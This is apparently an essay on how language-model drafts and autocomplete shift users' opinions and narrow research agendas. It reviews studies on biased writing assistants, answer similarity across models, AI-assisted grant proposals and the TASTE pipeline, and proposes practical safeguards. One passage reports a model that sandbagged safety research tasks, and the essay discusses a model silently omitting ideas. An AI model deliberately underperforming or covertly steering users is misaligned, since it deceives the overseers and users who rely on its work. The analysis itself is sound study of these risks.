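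Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so the assistant didn't simply write the posts for them. Rushing explains part of the effect, but people who took four to six minutes over their five sentences also moved towards the opinion in the assistant's suggestions.

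The effect carried over into people's stated opinions. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These shifts are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it, so they could only compare groups.

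Sterling Williams-Ceci led a larger follow-up, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments for PsyPost, a psychology news site. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. An assistant that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggestions. Opinions shifted less in a group that read the same arguments as a list before writing.

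The other experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes moved from that baseline towards the assistant's side, except in the control group. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result because it measures how much each person's views changed.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were imbalanced. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them noticed, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed. In the 2026 study, about three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

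Williams-Ceci and her colleagues expected a warning to reduce the shift in people's views, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. They told some people before the task that the assistant was biased, and others straight afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less. The study measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. It also wasn't designed to show why the shift happens. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or simply find the suggested arguments easier to remember.

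### How far these experiments carry over to research

A researcher editing a specification knows more about the subject than the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study, who earned $1.50 for six minutes of writing, and has to live with the result. The study also used a topic on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views. But even experts lack entrenched views on many research questions, and someone who asks a model for a first draft has often not made up their mind.

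The assistants were also biased on purpose. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. Researchers who ask a model to specify an honesty task don't tell it which side to take, so any lean in its draft would probably be weaker and harder to predict. A finished draft is also more like the list of arguments, which had less effect than suggestions made during writing. But a researcher who revises a draft line by line with a model's help would get both a finished draft and suggestions during writing.

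*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could only judge the ideas the assistant presented. The assistant could therefore influence them without changing their minds. The paper compares this to classic research which found that the public comes to consider issues important when news organisations make them prominent. According to the paper, its findings are not strictly causal and may depend on the assistant being opinionated.

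The most plausible way for a draft to shape a research project seems to me to be through what it leaves out. A team could throw out every bad criterion in a model's draft, agree with the rest, and still never consider what the draft didn't mention.

### How similar models' answers are

A slight influence on each editor would add up across a field if all the drafts were biased in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a self-help page. The researchers collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with similar embeddings have a similarity score close to 1.

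A single model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore not produce real diversity.

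Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team collected answers from people, which might also be similar, such as by describing time as a river.

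Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the weaver came fourth with 13.6%. To measure the spread, they used the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is idea *i*'s share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 research proposals are split evenly between two topics. The effective number is 2. If 85 proposals are on one topic and the other 15 are each on a topic of their own, it is 2.3. The two numbers are close, but the second set has 15 alternatives to the main topic that someone could take up, so anyone using this measure also needs to look at the shares.

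The models' metaphors look more like the second field. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, and 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the answers form just two clusters, but not that they are this concentrated. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the Hivemind, but they don't claim that it isn't real.

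Metaphors are very different from research problems. The closest result on research ideas comes from Si and colleagues, whose model wrote mostly near-duplicates. This repetition matters less if many people each ask for one idea and then develop it in their own way, so the result doesn't show that a field whose researchers use models studies fewer questions than it would without them.

### Grant proposals written with models

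A large study of US grant proposals comes closer to that question. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed confidential proposals from two large universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with all the awards the two agencies made public. The study covered 2021 to 2025 and estimated from the wording of each abstract how much of it a model had written or revised.

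They then measured how distinctive each proposal was by taking the average distance between its abstract's embedding and those of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the proposals by that distance. Abstracts with more signs of language model use were less distinctive in all four datasets. The differences were modest. High use of a model (the 75th percentile) was associated with a ranking about five percentile points lower than low use (the 25th) among NSF awards, and about four points lower among NIH awards.

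The analysis compares proposals by the same researcher, so the result can't be due only to cautious people using models more. Style doesn't seem to explain it either. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 while keeping the content, the average distinctiveness hardly changed.

However, Qian and colleagues stress that this is still a correlation. Researchers might use a model for the proposals they care about least, or for safe projects they can describe quickly, and those proposals would have been less distinctive anyway. The measure also shows how close a proposal is to recently funded work, not how varied the proposals are as a group. Qian and colleagues cite related work showing that AI can increase individual scientists' productivity and impact while narrowing the collective focus of science.

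I would treat the grant study as a reason to check for the effect in alignment, not as an estimate of its size there. The study's proposals span all the sciences that the two agencies fund, while alignment is a small, young field with far fewer funded projects to resemble. An alignment proposal could be similar to earlier work simply because the field has few established topics.

### Whose framing is in the TASTE proposals?

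The pipeline behind the TASTE proposals can be traced step by step, because Baig and colleagues published its main prompts. The prompts show that people made many of the choices that a reader might attribute to the model:

| Choice | Who made it | What it did to the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of safety research | Researchers at three organisations, through their 93 proposals | Supplied most of the questions, all the examples and the measure of similarity |
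| Topics to leave out | The people who wrote the prompts | Ruled out collusion and most interpretability |
| Which futures to plan for | The people who chose the background reading | Gave the model scenarios to work back from |
| What makes a good question | The prompt writers and experienced graders | Favoured "when does X fail?" over "does X work?" |
| How to narrow a broad question | Opus 4.6 | Turned unknown attacks into a test of what attackers know |
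| Which drafts survive | Opus 4.6 and an agent, with human comments on variety | Favoured drafts that resembled the human proposals |
| Final research questions | Opus 4.6 | Could change the question after selection |

The prompt's background reading, which is easy to overlook, included writing about how the future might go, and the model was told to work back from the scenarios in it. Someone who found those scenarios unlikely would have started somewhere else. One prompt is also inconsistent, because it lists interpretability among the approaches worth considering and then forbids all of it except probes.

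Another instruction told the model not to propose studying failures that don't exist, and the grader is told to check for evidence that the failure happens. This is a sensible guard against fanciful projects, but some alignment research concerns failures that nobody has seen yet because current models aren't capable of them, and a model following this instruction would tend to avoid those.

The model had the most unsupervised influence at the step in the last row of the table. When Opus 4.6 expanded the selected proposals, it was instructed to consider whether each research question was the right one and whether a sharper version existed. Baig and colleagues describe human feedback on selection but none on expansion, so this step could have changed a selected proposal's research question.

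A model's draft can therefore pass on one organisation's priorities to readers who think they are getting the model's view of the field. Selection for similarity also favours work close to what already exists, the same direction as the drift in the grant study. A reader who has the prompts can at least identify the source of each choice. Someone who asks a chatbot for an agenda can't, because the choices may come from its training data, its developer's instructions or the wording of the request.

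### Funders and mentors frame research too

One reply is that every research agenda has been shaped by some framing. Funders decide which problems get money, and Qian and colleagues describe federal funding as central to the direction and diversity of American science. Mentors pitch the projects that junior researchers choose from, as in Anthropic's Fellows Program. Fashion accounts for much of the remaining influence. In the August study, humans decided to select problems that were already measurable.

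I think this reply is right, so a model's draft should be compared with the drafts people would otherwise have used, not with a neutral agenda. A model could even do better on that comparison, since a student who relies on one mentor might see more options by asking a model.

People usually know who their funder is and what it wants, but, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, the opinions built into a language model may be accidental and hidden from its users and even its developers. Many groups also use the same few models, while funders and mentors vary more. How much this matters depends on how similar models' drafts are to one another compared with people's drafts, which the evidence doesn't settle.

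Funding decisions and model use may also reinforce each other. At the NIH, high model use was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher than low use. There was no significant difference at the NSF. If model use caused the increase at the NIH, researchers would have a reason to use models more, and their proposals would move closer to what the agency already funds. NIH projects with more model use also produced about 5% more papers, but most of the additional papers were not highly cited.

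A model might also have its own agenda, as a mentor can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently revealed that its model GPT-6 Astra had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on safety research tasks. If a model left a promising question out of a draft on purpose, a reader couldn't tell from the draft whether the model had simply not thought of it.

Someone who doesn't want the model's default framing can also ask for rival ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of models' answers. Their metaphor data suggest that asking for a list is an easy way to do this. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 things that models compared time to appeared only in such lists.

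For the constructed honesty task, a team could ask a language model for three specifications that define honesty differently. One might count false statements, another might measure what a reader ends up believing, and a third might compare the tested model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Each leads to a different experiment, and comparing them shows that counting false statements was one choice among several.

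Asking a model for other framings has limits. More varied answers aren't necessarily better, as the expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* suggest, and prompting failed to stop the near-duplicates in the study by Si and colleagues. People who don't notice a framing also won't think to ask for another, so the request has to be routine rather than something a team does when it becomes suspicious.

### Writing a human draft first

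Naaman, a researcher, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. The evidence is mixed on whether this habit protects people.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed it about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. This doesn't show how often they would have followed the AI if they hadn't answered first. In the 2026 writing study, participants had stated their opinions weeks in advance and shifted anyway. But choosing a number on a scale takes much less thought than writing a draft, so that study may understate how much writing a draft first would protect people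 from the model's influence.

Early tests for the 2023 experiment are more encouraging. When a participant argued strongly for one side, GPT-3's suggestions did too, despite the hidden instruction to argue the other. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the assigned side. A model without such instructions will probably adopt much of the framing in a draft a person gives it. This protects the person's framing but makes the model less likely to challenge it.

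A team that writes down its goal and success criterion before seeing the model's draft can compare them with the final version and ask why each change happened. Writing them down may not prevent the model from influencing the team, but it makes the influence visible. A few lines on what the team wants to know, how it would measure it and what it would count as failure would be enough.

### Using several models

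Jiang and colleagues' evidence suggests that asking several models is a weak safeguard on its own. If their metaphor data are a guide, 15 models would mostly give the same answer, as with the river metaphor in that study. Models can also share a blind spot, as when all five OpenAI models refused the vaccine essay in Zhang and colleagues' study of developers' rules.

Asking several models is still useful when they disagree, because a disagreement about what to measure shows the team a choice it has to make. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the models were trained on similar text. If a team has time for one extra step, I would ask one model for several conflicting framings rather than several models for one each. None of these studies compared the two approaches on research problems, so this is a guess from the metaphor data.

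### Recording who introduced each choice

Warnings about bias had no effect in the 2026 experiment, so a label that says "drafted with AI" probably won't protect readers either. A record of individual choices is more specific and lets someone later check whether anyone decided to leave out a topic.

Current disclosure rules don't go that far. The NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of generative AI, and since July 2025 the NIH has not treated applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. Baig and colleagues give a more detailed statement on AI use in the TASTE paper. They say that models wrote and filtered the proposals, classified the raters' disagreements, drafted some definitions, helped with code and the literature search, and edited text, while they designed the study and collected the human data themselves.

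That statement is organised by task. A record for a specification would be organised by choice, and for the constructed honesty task it might look like this:

| Choice in the specification | Who proposed it | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Count lies | Model | Accepted without discussion |
| Require at least 55 truthful answers | Person | Added after someone thought of the blanket refuser |
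| Leave half-truths out of the count | Model | Discussed and reversed |
| Test only facts the model knows | Model | Accepted without discussion |

The rows marked "accepted without discussion" are the ones to reopen. Filling in such a table takes a few minutes per draft if the team does it while editing, and reconstructing it months later would be nearly impossible. But most people in the experiments didn't think the assistant had influenced them, so they would have recorded its ideas in the table as their own. Saving the prompts and the model's drafts avoids relying on anyone's memory.

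### Comparing with an agenda drafted without models

The most direct test is to have one group draft an agenda with models and another draft one without. Someone else then puts both into the same format, and judges compare them without knowing which is which. The TASTE team's trial in a real selection meeting was blind in this way, but it compared the quality of single proposals and did not measure which topics were missing.

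Asking judges which agenda is better would probably produce noise, since the TASTE raters working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Judges can more easily agree on a count of what each agenda covers. They could list the topics in each, note which appear in only one, and compare the effective numbers and the shares. If the agenda drafted with models left out a topic that the other group considered important, the team could check the record of choices for a decision to omit it.

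Such a comparison needs people who haven't already absorbed the models' framing. Qian and colleagues found two distinct groups of abstracts in the grants from 2023 to 2025. One showed almost no sign of a model, and in the other a model had modified an estimated 10% to 15% of the text. So many researchers still wrote without models, though they may have used them to think. Agendas from 2021 would avoid that problem, but they are too old to cover much about how current systems fail.

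A team would also need more than one agenda drafted with models and more than one drafted without, because two groups working without models would disagree with each other too. With three of each, it could see whether the agendas drafted with models differ from the ones drafted without more than the ones drafted without differ among themselves. If all six cover the same topics, the models may have changed nothing, or everyone may have learned the field from the same papers.
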